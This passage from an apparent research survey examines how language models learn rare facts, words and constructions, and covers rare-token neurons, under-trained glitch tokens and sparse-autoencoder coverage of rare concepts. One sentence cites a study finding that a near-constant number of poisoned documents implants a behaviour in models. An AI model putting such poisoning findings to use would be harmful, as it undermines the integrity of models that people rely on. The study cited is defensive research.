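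The result is also a correlation. Nobody retrained these models with more or fewer examples of a relation to see whether its map got better or worse, because that would be very expensive. Relations that differ in frequency also differ in other ways, and some of those differences could matter as much. When Merullo and colleagues added eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit's skin, the correlation with frequency was only 0.42. They suspect that counting pairs is a poor measure for these relations, since a text can explain what a historian does without using the phrase in the dataset.

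Alternatively, how easily a fact can be decoded may depend more on the subject than on the relation. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) fitted maps for 28 relations in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness ranged from 7.5% for a person's father to 87.5% for a country's capital. The researchers then read out the model's likely continuations for each subject after the neutral prompt "is known for", without giving their method any information about the relation. Relations whose eventual answers ranked higher in this readout tended to have more faithful maps, with a rank correlation of 0.74. A capital may be easy to decode because it is already prominent in the model's representation of the country.

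Frequent co-occurrence could plausibly cause that prominence, so the two explanations are compatible. But Rohweder and colleagues also found that the number of possible answers matters. Maps for a person's father or mother, which have hundreds of possible answers, did much worse than the readout predicted. Maps for the gender of a first name did better because there are only two possible answers. The frequency of the answer's token made almost no difference. A threshold estimated from about two dozen relations could easily reflect some of these differences as well as frequency.

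The counts themselves have errors. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (*LMEnt*, 2025) labelled mentions of entities throughout English Wikipedia, including indirect ones such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills, and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on the result. For at least two-thirds of the entities they tested, the labels found more correct mentions than a search for names did. Searching for every known alias gave worse results, because "Buffalo" is also a city and an animal. If counts based on names miss many mentions, a threshold of 1,000 could really mean considerably more than 1,000 exposures.

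Gottesman and colleagues used these labels to study individual facts. The number of passages that mentioned both the subject and the answer was a better predictor of whether a model answered correctly than the number that mentioned either one alone. Their models correctly answered about 7% of all the questions in a standard test, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appeared together. Larger models did better on facts with 100 or more shared passages, but hardly any better on rarer ones.

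They found no clean cut-off, though. Their 1-billion-parameter model learned about 8% of the facts in the rarest group, which appeared in one to ten passages. It also forgot roughly 5% of the facts in the most common group, which appeared in more than 1,000 passages. The common facts it answered correctly had more passages that named both entities. Passages that used a pronoun or a description instead seem to have helped less.

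### Does the count matter, or the share?

Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that the number of occurrences a fact needs does not grow with the training corpus. A thousand occurrences were enough both at 41 billion tokens, where they amount to 24 per billion, and at 2 trillion, where they amount to 0.5 per billion. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, likewise found that a near-constant number of documents implanted a behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest.

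Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models with up to half a billion parameters on biographies of invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a model had stored. They counted each appearance of a fact as one exposure, whatever the wording.

The models stored up to about 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures per fact, and about 1 bit after 100. Each person's details amount to about 48 bits, so a model with 100 million parameters could hold roughly four million people at 1,000 exposures and two million at 100. Cutting exposures tenfold only halved capacity, which doesn't look like a threshold.

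Those models were trained only on the biographies, however. Allen-Zhu and Li then filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The original people still had 100 exposures each, but the models' capacity for facts about them fell by a factor of 20. Increasing the exposures to 1,000 made up for most of this loss, leaving capacity only 1.3 times lower than with 100 exposures and no extra text.

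When the extra text instead described the same 1,000 people over and over, capacity didn't fall. The original biographies appeared the same number of times and made up one-eighth of the text in both cases, so the difference came from how much unpredictable material the rest of the text contained. Putting a special token at the start of every useful biography, much as a web address might mark text from an encyclopedia, reduced the capacity loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2.

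Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a case where more exposures did not help. They mixed similar biographies into ordinary web text. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30%. Even when they extended training at a 20% share until each biography had appeared about 3,000 times, accuracy stayed near zero. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many biographies, accuracy rose from near zero at a 30% share to 80% at a 40% share.

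Each biography was rare even when the share was large. Given the lengths of the training runs, a 30% share means that each biography appeared about nine times per billion tokens for the smaller model. For the larger model, the jump came at between two and three appearances per billion. At one mention per billion tokens, thulium would fall below both rates.

Gu and colleagues compare the model to someone packing a knapsack. If a fact comes up with frequency p per token, storing one bit of it reduces loss by p bits per token on average. Using the same capacity for patterns in the web text would reduce loss by some other amount, v. The fact is worth storing only if p is greater than v, and training for longer changes neither. A larger model already covers the more valuable web patterns, which makes v smaller, so rarer facts become worth storing. The share at which learning began did fall with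 model size, roughly as a power law, for both the invented biographies and real facts from Wikipedia.

By the same reasoning, training on fewer biographies could help a model memorise more of them. Gu and colleagues removed some at random, so that the rest appeared more often in the same share of the text. The model then memorised significantly more biographies in total.

The knapsack doesn't explain Allen-Zhu and Li's result as well, because the 100 million extra people appeared too rarely to be worth storing. They seem to have slowed learning instead. Badhe and colleagues describe a possible mechanism, in which a rare fact changes the weights only occasionally and updates from other data can overwrite those changes before the fact appears again.

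Skills may have a similar limit. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports that small models failed to learn the correct way to compare two entities when examples of the task were too sparse in the training text. On natural text, OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned it and relied on shortcuts such as how common each entity was. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter models learned it.

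These results suggest that a fact must appear often enough for a model to learn it, and must also make up a large enough share of the training data for a model of limited size to retain it. OLMo-7B's threshold of about one co-occurrence per 2 billion tokens is well below the frequencies at which Gu and colleagues' small models failed, as their theory would predict for a larger model. But Gu and colleagues saw similar jumps in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, so larger models still have a threshold, though a lower one.

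### Rare words

Algayres and colleagues compared words with the same count in corpora of different sizes. Their benchmark, LongTail-Swap, groups words by how often they occur in a model's training text, from once to more than 512 times. The large model Llama 3.1 405B wrote the sentences, and swapping words between them produced incorrect versions, such as a boat sleeping on a mat. A small model passes if it gives the correct sentences a higher probability than the incorrect ones.

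The test of word meaning includes only items that can be solved from a single example. The researchers took a sentence from the training text, replaced the rare word with the invented word "blick", and asked the large model which of two new sentences used "blick" correctly. They kept an item only if the large model answered correctly every time. Even when a small model fails on one of these items, the training text contained enough information about the word for a more capable model to answer correctly.

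The 16 small models, eight for each corpus, lost accuracy on rare words in every part of the benchmark. Chance is 50%, and the table gives the average drop from the most common words to the rarest:

| Test | Trained on 10 million words | Trained on 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Word meaning | 31.9 points | 29.1 points |
| Inflection ("sleep" or "sleeping") | 19.9 points | 17.5 points |
| Agreement ("this" or "these") | 12.6 points | 7.9 points |
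| Average | 20.8 points | 16.3 points |

A word's rarity lowers accuracy less on grammar than on meaning, probably because endings such as "-s" and "-ed" are common even when the words they attach to are rare. Models that read text one character at a time, and so always see the ending separately, lost only a little accuracy on grammar for rare words but a lot on meaning.

When a word appeared equally often in both corpora, models trained on the larger one generally handled it better, even though it made up a tenth as large a share of the text. Algayres and colleagues suggest that more text helps a model learn the word's contexts better. The exception came when they gave every word its own token, so that a model couldn't use familiar fragments. Accuracy on the meaning of words seen once then fell to chance with the larger corpus but not with the smaller one. They think the model may have forgotten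 these words because it had to fit much more text into the same number of parameters.

The benchmark also shows that a model's design matters more for rare words. For word meaning in the larger corpus, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.8 times as wide on the rarest words as on the most common. Placing one training sentence that contained the word before the test sentence raised accuracy by about 5 points on average for words seen fewer than eight times, even though the models had already trained on that sentence.

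These tests measure behaviour, so they don't show how a model represents a rare word. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) examined the vectors that models assign to words at the input and found that those of common words settled early in training. Each occurrence of a rare word moved its vector further, but rare words occurred so seldom that most of their vectors still resembled the random values they had started with. Part of what a probe reads from such a vector may therefore be left over from initialisation.

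### Learning a rare construction from common ones

If general knowledge of language helps with rare words, it might also make up for having no examples. Misra and Mahowald tested this with phrases like "a beautiful five days". They trained three 12-layer models from scratch on each of several versions of their 100-million-word corpus. When they removed sentences, they repeated others to keep the amount of text the same.

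A model had to score the correct phrase higher than four corrupted ones, such as "a five beautiful days" and "a five days". Removing the 2,448 known examples from the training corpus lowered accuracy only from about 70% to 47%. Models that only track sequences of two or four words had 0% accuracy even when trained on the full corpus.

The researchers' search could have missed a few examples, so they tested whether models could learn from so few. They rewrote 300 of the examples in a word order that English doesn't allow. Models trained on the altered corpus got no better at that order, which suggests that a few hundred missed examples could not account for the 47%.

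In another version, the researchers rewrote every example as "five beautiful a days". The models scored only about 37% on this word order, despite seeing more than 2,000 examples of it. They scored about 43% on the real order, which they had never seen. A construction that fits the rest of the language was easier to learn from no examples than one that doesn't fit was from thousands.

To find out what helped the model learn the unseen construction, Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions from the corpus. English often treats a measured amount as a single thing, as in "a few days" or "six months is a long time", and the corpus had 62,744 sentences of this kind. Removing them made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average, while removing a much larger amount of random text had a smaller effect. Phrases like "the beautiful five days" look more similar to the unseen construction,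 but removing all 15,781 of them made almost no difference.

Adjectives follow "a" about 15 times as often as numbers do, and evening this out also made the construction less likely. The change affected the simple four-word models too, so some of the learning may come from surface statistics rather than from anything about measured amounts. Removing related constructions had much less effect when the models had seen the construction itself.

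The variety of the examples also mattered. The researchers split the 2,448 examples into one half with many different adjectives, numbers and nouns and another that repeated the same few. Models trained on the varied half generally gave higher probabilities to new examples. Two constructions that appear equally often can therefore give a model different amounts of evidence.

The study covers one English construction, and it measures which phrases a model prefers, not how the model encodes them. It does show that a model can sometimes learn about something that never appears in its training data. This may not extend far to facts, because a rare fact doesn't always follow from more common patterns. Badhe and colleagues point out that a model can often lower its loss on a rare fact by predicting a typical answer, for example that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. Chemical symbols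 offer another example, since many are the first two letters of the element's name. A model that applied this pattern to thulium would answer Th, the symbol for thorium. Thulium's symbol is Tm, and a model can only learn that from text that mentions it.

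## Do models have neurons reserved for rare tokens?

In the last layer of GPT-2 and Pythia models, about 1% of the neurons affect predictions of rare tokens much more than the other neurons do. *Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025) calls them rare-token neurons. The published experiments don't show whether these neurons hold information about particular rare tokens or simply make the model more or less likely to predict rare tokens in general.

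### Two hypotheses and a test

Liu, Wang and Li compare two hypotheses. Under the modular hypothesis, a model has a separate module for rare tokens, with a cluster of neurons and some attention heads that direct rare tokens to those neurons. (Attention heads move information between tokens.) Under the distributed hypothesis, the specialised neurons are scattered through layers that all tokens share. They act together but receive their input through the same attention heads as every other neuron.

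To measure a neuron's influence, the researchers used *mean ablation*, a method they took from Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. It replaces the neuron's activation with its average over many tokens, so that the neuron no longer responds to the text. Suppose neuron i has activation nᵢ on the current token, average activation n̄ᵢ and output vector wᵢ. Let x be the residual stream after the last layer, which is the running total of what all the layers have added. The test has three steps:

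- Replace the activation, which changes the residual stream to x̃ = x + (n̄ᵢ − nᵢ)wᵢ.
- Compute the next-token probabilities from x̃, and record how much the loss on the correct token changes.
- Average the absolute size of this change over many rare tokens, then rank the neurons by the result.

The score doesn't reflect the direction of the change, so a neuron that makes rare tokens less likely can rank as high as one that makes them more likely.

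The researchers sampled 25,088 tokens from C4, a corpus of web text. They excluded the rarest tokens, those below the point where the frequency curve bends sharply, because these behaved inconsistently. Of the remaining tokens, they classed those below the 15th percentile of frequency as rare and the rest as common. They report that other percentile cut-offs gave similar patterns.

These tokens are only mildly rare, since each was common enough to get its own vocabulary entry. Under Zipf's law, the token ranked 45,000th in a vocabulary of 50,000 would occur about twice per million tokens, or 2,000 times as often as thulium in the earlier example. The true figure is probably lower, because the rarest tokens occur less often than Zipf's law predicts.

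### A plateau of influential neurons

For rare tokens, the ranking of neurons by influence had three parts. In the middle, influence fell as a power of rank. The top 1% or so of neurons formed a plateau, with more influence than this power law predicts, and among the least influential neurons, influence fell much faster than predicted. Liu, Wang and Li found no plateau for common tokens. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons in its last layer, so a plateau of 1% would contain about 64.

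The plateau appears under more than one definition of rarity. In an earlier paper, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), the same researchers studied correctly spelled English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary. In Pythia-410M, the plateau contained 1.7% of the last layer's neurons. It was absent early in training and grew gradually.

They then tested whether the plateau neurons work together. For each group of neurons, they counted the independent patterns of activity (principal components) needed to explain 95% of the variance in the group's activations. Dividing this count by the number of neurons gives the effective dimension ratio. A lower ratio suggests more coordination, because fewer patterns are needed to describe neurons that are active together. They also measured modularity, which is higher when a group divides into subgroups with strong internal links and weak links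 between them.

| Model | Effective dimension ratio: plateau | Random neurons | Modularity: plateau | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

The plateau neurons had a lower effective dimension ratio in all five models. Coordination could explain this, but the ratio also falls when some neurons vary more than others. For example, it takes 95 components to explain 95% of the variance of 100 independent neurons with equal variance. If half of the neurons have ten times the variance of the other half, it takes only 73, even though the neurons are still independent. Plateau neurons were selected for being unusually influential, so their variances could easily be more uneven than those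 of a random group.

More direct measurements in *Emergent Specialization* show at most weak coordination. Across five models, the average correlation ranged from 0.004 to 0.036 between neurons that boost rare tokens and from 0.011 to 0.052 between neurons that suppress them. In GPT-2 Large, both averages were slightly below the average for random neurons.

The evidence against a module is also weaker than it first appears. Neurons in a layer have no meaningful position, since changing their order would not change what the layer computes. What Liu, Wang and Li call spatial clustering is therefore a pattern of statistical links between neurons. They measured these links by how much information each neuron's activity gives about another's. They conclude there is no clustering because the difference in modularity between plateau neurons and random ones was inconsistent across models and statistically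 significant only in Pythia 2.8B. But the plateau neurons had higher modularity in all five models, and theirs was about twice as high in the Pythia models. A closely related study, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), reports much lower modularity for the plateau neurons of Pythia-410M, between 0.03 and 0.05, which is similar to that of random groups.

The test also has a design flaw, because a low modularity score would not rule out a module for rare tokens. The network included only plateau neurons, so modularity measures whether they split into subgroups. It would be low if they all belonged to one tightly linked module. A better test would compare the links among plateau neurons with their links to the rest of the layer.

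The results on attention are clearer, and suggest that no single late head is dedicated to sending rare tokens to the plateau neurons. Liu, Wang and Li examined the heads in the last two layers and found that attention patterns for rare and common tokens were highly correlated, at 0.89. Removing a single head they had selected for its influence changed the plateau neurons' activity no more than removing a random head. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced the activity by 45 to 50%. Some routing could still happen in earlier layers. GPT-2 and Pythia have no mixture-of-experts layers, so the results don't show whether models with such layers send rare tokens to particular experts.

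### Rare content, or an adjustment for frequency?

A neuron can affect rare tokens without storing anything about them. Stolfo and colleagues had already found *token-frequency neurons*, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons help move a model's predictions towards or away from the overall token frequencies in its training data. A model with no other information does best to predict those frequencies. They also found that the less certain Pythia-410M was, the closer its predictions came to them.

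One of these neurons, number 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M, suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves predictions towards the overall token frequencies because the model, on average, predicts common tokens even more often than their frequency justifies.

A neuron like this could produce a plateau for rare tokens alone. Suppose that replacing its activation with the average adds 0.05 × ln(f) to the score of every token, where f is the token's frequency. The effect on the correct token depends on how its frequency compares with those of the other likely tokens. If those typically have a frequency of one in 1,000, a correct token with that frequency keeps almost the same probability. For a correct token that occurs once in a million, ln(f) is 6.9 lower, so its loss rises by about 0.35 and its probability falls by about 29%. The neuron would rank high for rare tokens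 and much lower for common ones.

The ranking also favours such neurons over neurons with specific content, because it averages over all the rare tokens in the sample. If a neuron matters for only one rare token in a sample of 1,000, and ablating it raises the loss on that token by 5, its average effect is 0.005, far below the 0.35 of a neuron that shifts every rare token a little. A neuron that stored something about one obscure word would therefore rank very low, however important it was for that word.

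*Entropy neurons*, which Stolfo and colleagues also studied, could be in the plateau for a similar reason. They write to directions of the residual stream that hardly affect any token's score. The model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing the scores, so adding length in these directions shrinks everything else. This brings the scores closer together and makes the model less confident, which helps when the correct token is one the model considered unlikely, as rare tokens often are. The rescaling explained about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, but only 30 to 40% in Pythia models.

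Stolfo and colleagues' own method for finding token-frequency neurons could show which explanation is right for the plateau. Let v be the vector of log token frequencies minus their mean, l the model's scores for all tokens, and l′ the scores after ablating a neuron. They restored the part of the scores that lies along v:

l̃ = l′ + ((l·v − l′·v) / ‖v‖²) v

If the change in loss mostly disappears after this correction, the neuron was acting mainly through token frequency. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, the correction removed about 60% of the effect for some neurons. Liu, Wang and Li used the ablation without the correction, so their scores include any effect of shifting all rare tokens together.

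The next experiment is to repeat the ranking with this correction while holding the rescaling fixed to remove the effect of entropy neurons. Any plateau neurons that still had a large effect might store content. Researchers could then compare how these neurons affect equally rare tokens from different subjects, such as chemistry and football. A neuron that stores information about chemistry should affect mainly the chemistry tokens, while one that adjusts for rarity should affect both groups about equally.

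Until someone runs that experiment, adjustment for frequency seems the more likely explanation for most of the plateau. The rarest 15% of a 50,000-token vocabulary is 7,500 tokens, and a hundred or so neurons could hardly store separate information about each one. A model can also perform poorly on rare tokens without having a separate mechanism for them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), which uses token frequency to test for specialised circuits, cites earlier work in which the attention heads that copy repeated text did worse on rare tokens, even though copying takes the same steps for any token.

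### Tokens the model has almost never seen

Some of the tokens below Liu, Wang and Li's cut-off may hardly have appeared in the models' training text. This can happen because developers usually train the tokenizer separately, often on different text. The tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly merging pairs of adjacent pieces that often occur together, so a username that is common in its training text can become a single token even if the language model's training text hardly contains it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a username that is one token in GPT-2's vocabulary. Such tokens are called *glitch tokens* when they make a model behave strangely, for example by producing a different word when asked to repeat them.

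Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these tokens from a model's weights, without its training data. A model looks up each input token in the *embedding matrix*, a table with one row of numbers per token. During training, the input side of the model updates a token's row only when the token appears in the text. Otherwise the row stays at its starting value, which is usually small, or weight decay shrinks it towards zero. Rows with unusually small values therefore point to tokens that the model has rarely or never seen.

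This doesn't work when a model uses the same matrix for input and output, as GPT-2 does. The output side scores every possible next token at every step, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. Tokens that never appear are always wrong, so training pushes all their rows in a similar direction. For these models, Land and Bartolo average the rows of tokens known to be unused to get a reference vector u. They then compute the cosine distance between each row e and u, 1 − (e·u)/(‖e‖‖u‖). The smaller the distance, the more likely the token is under-trained.

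Land and Bartolo then tested the 2% of tokens with the most suspicious scores, leaving out incomplete characters and tokens that ordinary text never produces. They prompted the model to repeat each token and counted the token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1% in every prompt. For OLMo v1.7, they could also compare the scores with the training data. The scores tracked how often each token appeared, across counts spanning ten orders of magnitude, so they reflect frequency beyond the extreme cases. When the researchers tested all 49,575 eligible tokens in this model, it failed to repeat 191, and 175 of those were in the top 2%.

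Confirmed tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1% of the vocabulary. A mismatch between the training data of the tokenizer and the model seems to be a major cause. Pythia 6.7B and OLMo v1.7 use nearly the same tokenizer, which was trained on the Pile. Pythia was also trained on the Pile and had 14 confirmed tokens, while OLMo was trained on other data and had 178.

Other under-trained tokens are left over from the merging process. GPT-2 has a token for " TheNitrome", which is mostly useful as a step towards the longer " TheNitromeFan". In the code model StarCoder2, a single document illustrating the maximum length of Java variable names produced several useless long tokens. *From Where Words Come* (2026) found that 44% of StarCoder2's under-trained tokens came from variable names or parts of them.

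*Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) added Estonian tokens to Llama 3's vocabulary in two ways, continued training the model, and measured how far the new embeddings moved from their starting values. The simpler method produced more tokens that were rare in Estonian text. More of that method's embeddings stayed close to their starting values, and weight decay shrank them more.

### Measurements on current models

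The same pattern holds in recent models. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (November 2026) examined four models, including Qwen3.8-27B. Their vocabularies have tokens for single bytes. Of the 256 possible byte values, 13 can never appear in valid UTF-8, the standard encoding for text. In all four models, the rows for exactly those 13 were far shorter than those for the other byte tokens outside the basic English character set, and remained near their starting values.

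For ordinary tokens in Qwen3.8-27B, the typical length of a row rose with frequency, from 0.78 for tokens that occur about six times per billion to 1.11 for those that occur about 180 times per million. It then fell to 1.05 for the most frequent tokens. The overall rank correlation between length and frequency was 0.68, so length can be used to estimate roughly how often a token appeared in a model's training data.

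However, short rows don't identify every problem token. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) reports about 936 tokens with very short rows in gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model that shares a tokenizer with GPT-5. Most were reserved tokens or unused bytes. But many junk tokens, such as phrases from Chinese spam websites, had unusually long rows. GPT-5 could translate some of these, so it had probably seen them in training, but it couldn't translate others. Finke doesn't know why the rows are long. A commenter pointed out that many factors affect a row's length, and that the weight-decay explanation assumes the model has separate input and output matrices.

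The shortest rows also include many tokens with some training. *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (2026) checked 97 tokens that Land and Bartolo's method had confirmed in a model where the method uses cosine distance instead of length. Fifty were among the shortest tenth of rows, compared with about ten expected by chance. In Pythia, most of the shortest rows belonged to tokens with less training, and only the extreme cases had no training. In GPT-2, the relationship can reverse on the output side, where *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that many of the longest vectors belong to rare tokens, including glitch tokens.

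Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, used a much broader definition. They asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and called a token a glitch if the model failed any task. By this standard, 11.9% (Qwen3.8-27B) to 19.5% (Mistral-7B) of tokens were glitches. Models failed to repeat about 7 to 10% of tokens. These rates are not comparable with those of Land and Bartolo, who tested only the most suspicious 2% of tokens and counted a token only if the model failed on every prompt.

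A failure on these tasks doesn't show that a token was rare in training either. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B have the same vocabulary, but the larger model had 28% fewer glitch tokens, so failures depend on a model's ability as well as its data.

Tang and colleagues also found that a model can often handle the same text when it is split into different tokens. For each glitch token, they searched for a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same string and gave the model that sequence instead. This fixed 85% of the glitch tokens on average, without changing the model's weights. For example, when given the single token "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, the model described a game about building forts, but it gave a relevant answer after the replacement. The model had information about the library that it couldn't access from the single token. A probe or sparse autoencoder that examined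 only activations from the single token could therefore miss a feature that the model has.

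## How large must a sparse autoencoder be to contain a rare concept?

To have an even chance of containing a latent for a concept, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs roughly as many working latents as there are tokens between mentions of the concept. A concept mentioned once in a million tokens of training text needs about a million working latents. Thulium, mentioned once in a billion tokens, would need about a billion. This rule comes from Templeton and colleagues, who looked for several hundred concepts in three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

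### The coverage study

The three SAEs had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents, and all took activations from the middle layer of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. Many latents were dead, meaning that they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left about 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million alive.

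To test for a concept, the researchers gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and identified the five latents most active on the last token. They had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to. A human rater then judged whether any of the explanations gave the concept, or some part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to. An explanation that mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman failed, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

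When asked, the model could list all 32 London boroughs, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. But even in the largest SAE, the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

They then measured how coverage depends on frequency in four families of concepts: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Each family had 100 to 200 concepts, ranging from common to very rare. They chose concepts whose names are single words with few other meanings, so they could estimate each concept's frequency by searching for its name in text similar to the SAEs' training data.

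### A rule for the size

In each SAE, the share of concepts with their own latent rose with concept frequency along an S-shaped curve. The curve had no sharp cut-off, so some concepts had a latent while more common ones did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts. The frequency above which more than half of concepts had a latent was similar in all four families, and was always slightly below 1 divided by the number of alive latents. When the researchers multiplied each frequency by the number of alive latents, the curves for the three SAEs nearly coincided.

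The table applies the rule to three frequencies. The last column assumes that a concept must appear 1,000 times in an SAE's training data for the SAE to form a latent for it. This threshold is only illustrative.

| Frequency of the concept | Alive latents for an even chance | Tokens containing 1,000 mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per million tokens | about 1 million | 1 billion |
| 1 per 12 million tokens | about 12 million | 12 billion |
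| 1 per billion tokens | about 1 billion | 1 trillion |

The smallest SAE had just enough alive latents for the first row, and the largest had just enough for the second. No SAE in the study came close to the third. If 65% of its latents were dead, as in the largest SAE, an SAE would need nearly three billion latents to have a billion alive. Even for a model as small as Gemma-2-2B, the billion alive latents alone would have about 4.6 trillion weights, more than a thousand times as many as the model itself.

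The training data would have to grow too. Templeton and colleagues point out that if an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the data it needs is proportional to the number of features. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to the number of latents times the amount of data, so it grows with the square of the SAE's size. Going from 12 million alive latents to a billion would take about 83 times as much data and about 7,000 times as much computation. They think their SAEs are probably "orders of magnitude short" of containing all the model's features. By their estimate, finding every feature in every layer with current methods would take much more computation than training the model did. Another way to satisfy the rule would be to train the SAE on text that mentions the concept more often.

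The rule might hold for a simple reason. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) shows that if every feature is either on or off, the best use of N latents is to give one to each of the N most frequent features, since these reduce the average loss most. If the features also follow Zipf's law, the Nth most frequent feature's frequency is proportional to 1/N. The product of the threshold frequency and the number of latents would then be the same at every size, as it was in the study. Templeton and colleagues mention Zipf's law as a possible explanation, but it doesn't explain why the product is close to 1.

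The count of alive latents is uncertain in large SAEs. A latent that fired only on a concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens would look dead in about 43% of 10-million-token samples, assuming independent mentions, so the largest SAE may have had more alive latents than the researchers counted. Counting the alive latents in an SAE with a billion of them would require a sample of several billion tokens.

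### Limits of the coverage test

The SAEs' training data closely resembled the model's, so the threshold could depend on how often a concept appears in either dataset. The rule may therefore fail for concepts too rare for the model to have learned, however large the SAE is.

The frequencies are also approximate, because the name search gave some false matches, as with "lead", and missed passages that describe a thing without naming it. If those passages also help an SAE learn the concept, the true threshold is higher than the measured one. The rule may not apply to features that have no name to search for, such as an intention to deceive.

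A concept without its own latent can still be present in the reconstructed activation, because several broader latents may identify it together. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. The London boroughs that lack their own latents may be represented this way.

The same possibility weakens an argument that models have vast numbers of undiscovered features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), Chris Olah notes that the largest SAE had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He assumes at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. He calls these undiscovered features a kind of dark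 matter and thinks those below some frequency may be effectively impossible to find without a breakthrough. But his estimate assumes that each place has its own feature, and the model needs far fewer if it combines features for the street, the neighbourhood and the type of business.

Larger SAEs can also do better on a coverage test by chance. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched latents to labelled concepts in images, such as the colour of a bird's underparts. Even an untrained SAE scored steadily higher as the number of latents rose from 128 to 4,096, because more latents give more chances of an accidental match. The test on Claude 3 Sonnet is less prone to this, since the rater saw five explanations whatever the size of the SAE. Running the same test on an untrained SAE would show whether chance matches still affect the result.

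A latent can pass the test without firing every time the concept appears. To measure how often latents fire when their concept is present, Anthropic researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search text for four concepts, reading about 20 million tokens for each. Anthropic reports that this was still too little text to test the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. For something as rare as thulium, researchers would have to collect or write the test passages themselves.

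### Feature splitting

Some of the extra latents in a larger SAE represent parts of concepts that a smaller SAE already covered. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) called this feature splitting. In the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, one latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Other latents were new. For example, the two larger SAEs had a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents of the smallest.

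Splitting can help with rare concepts. Near the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues found latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, which are rarer concepts than San Francisco. But a latent can also stand for a combination of common features that often occur together, such as a tree beside a pavement. According to a comment on Demian Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), an SAE that uses latents for such combinations may miss less common features entirely.

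Michaud, Gorton and McGrath describe a more extreme version of this problem. Some features may have more than one dimension, for example if the model represents the time of the week as a position on a circle. An SAE can keep reducing its loss slightly by using more latents to cover the circle, each responding to a shorter arc. In one simulation, the most frequent feature behaved like this and all the others were either on or off. An SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because nearly all the other latents went to the most frequent feature. Such an SAE would contain far fewer rare concepts than its number of alive latents suggests.

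Michaud, Gorton and McGrath don't know whether this happens in real models. When they trained SAEs on artificial features that could also vary in strength, extra latents soon stopped helping, so the problem may be rare in practice.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about larger SAEs. They argue that as an SAE grows, it recovers more of a fixed set of basic features, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE, and more common features were more likely to persist. The larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and a larger number of specific ones.

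In one of the models, a latent for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, because narrower latents for beginnings such as "ab" activated on some of those words instead. This splitting partly reversed in the largest SAEs, where the broad latent was accurate again. When the researchers let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents per text as the largest ones, the drop in accuracy disappeared. This suggests that the limit on active latents caused much of the splitting.

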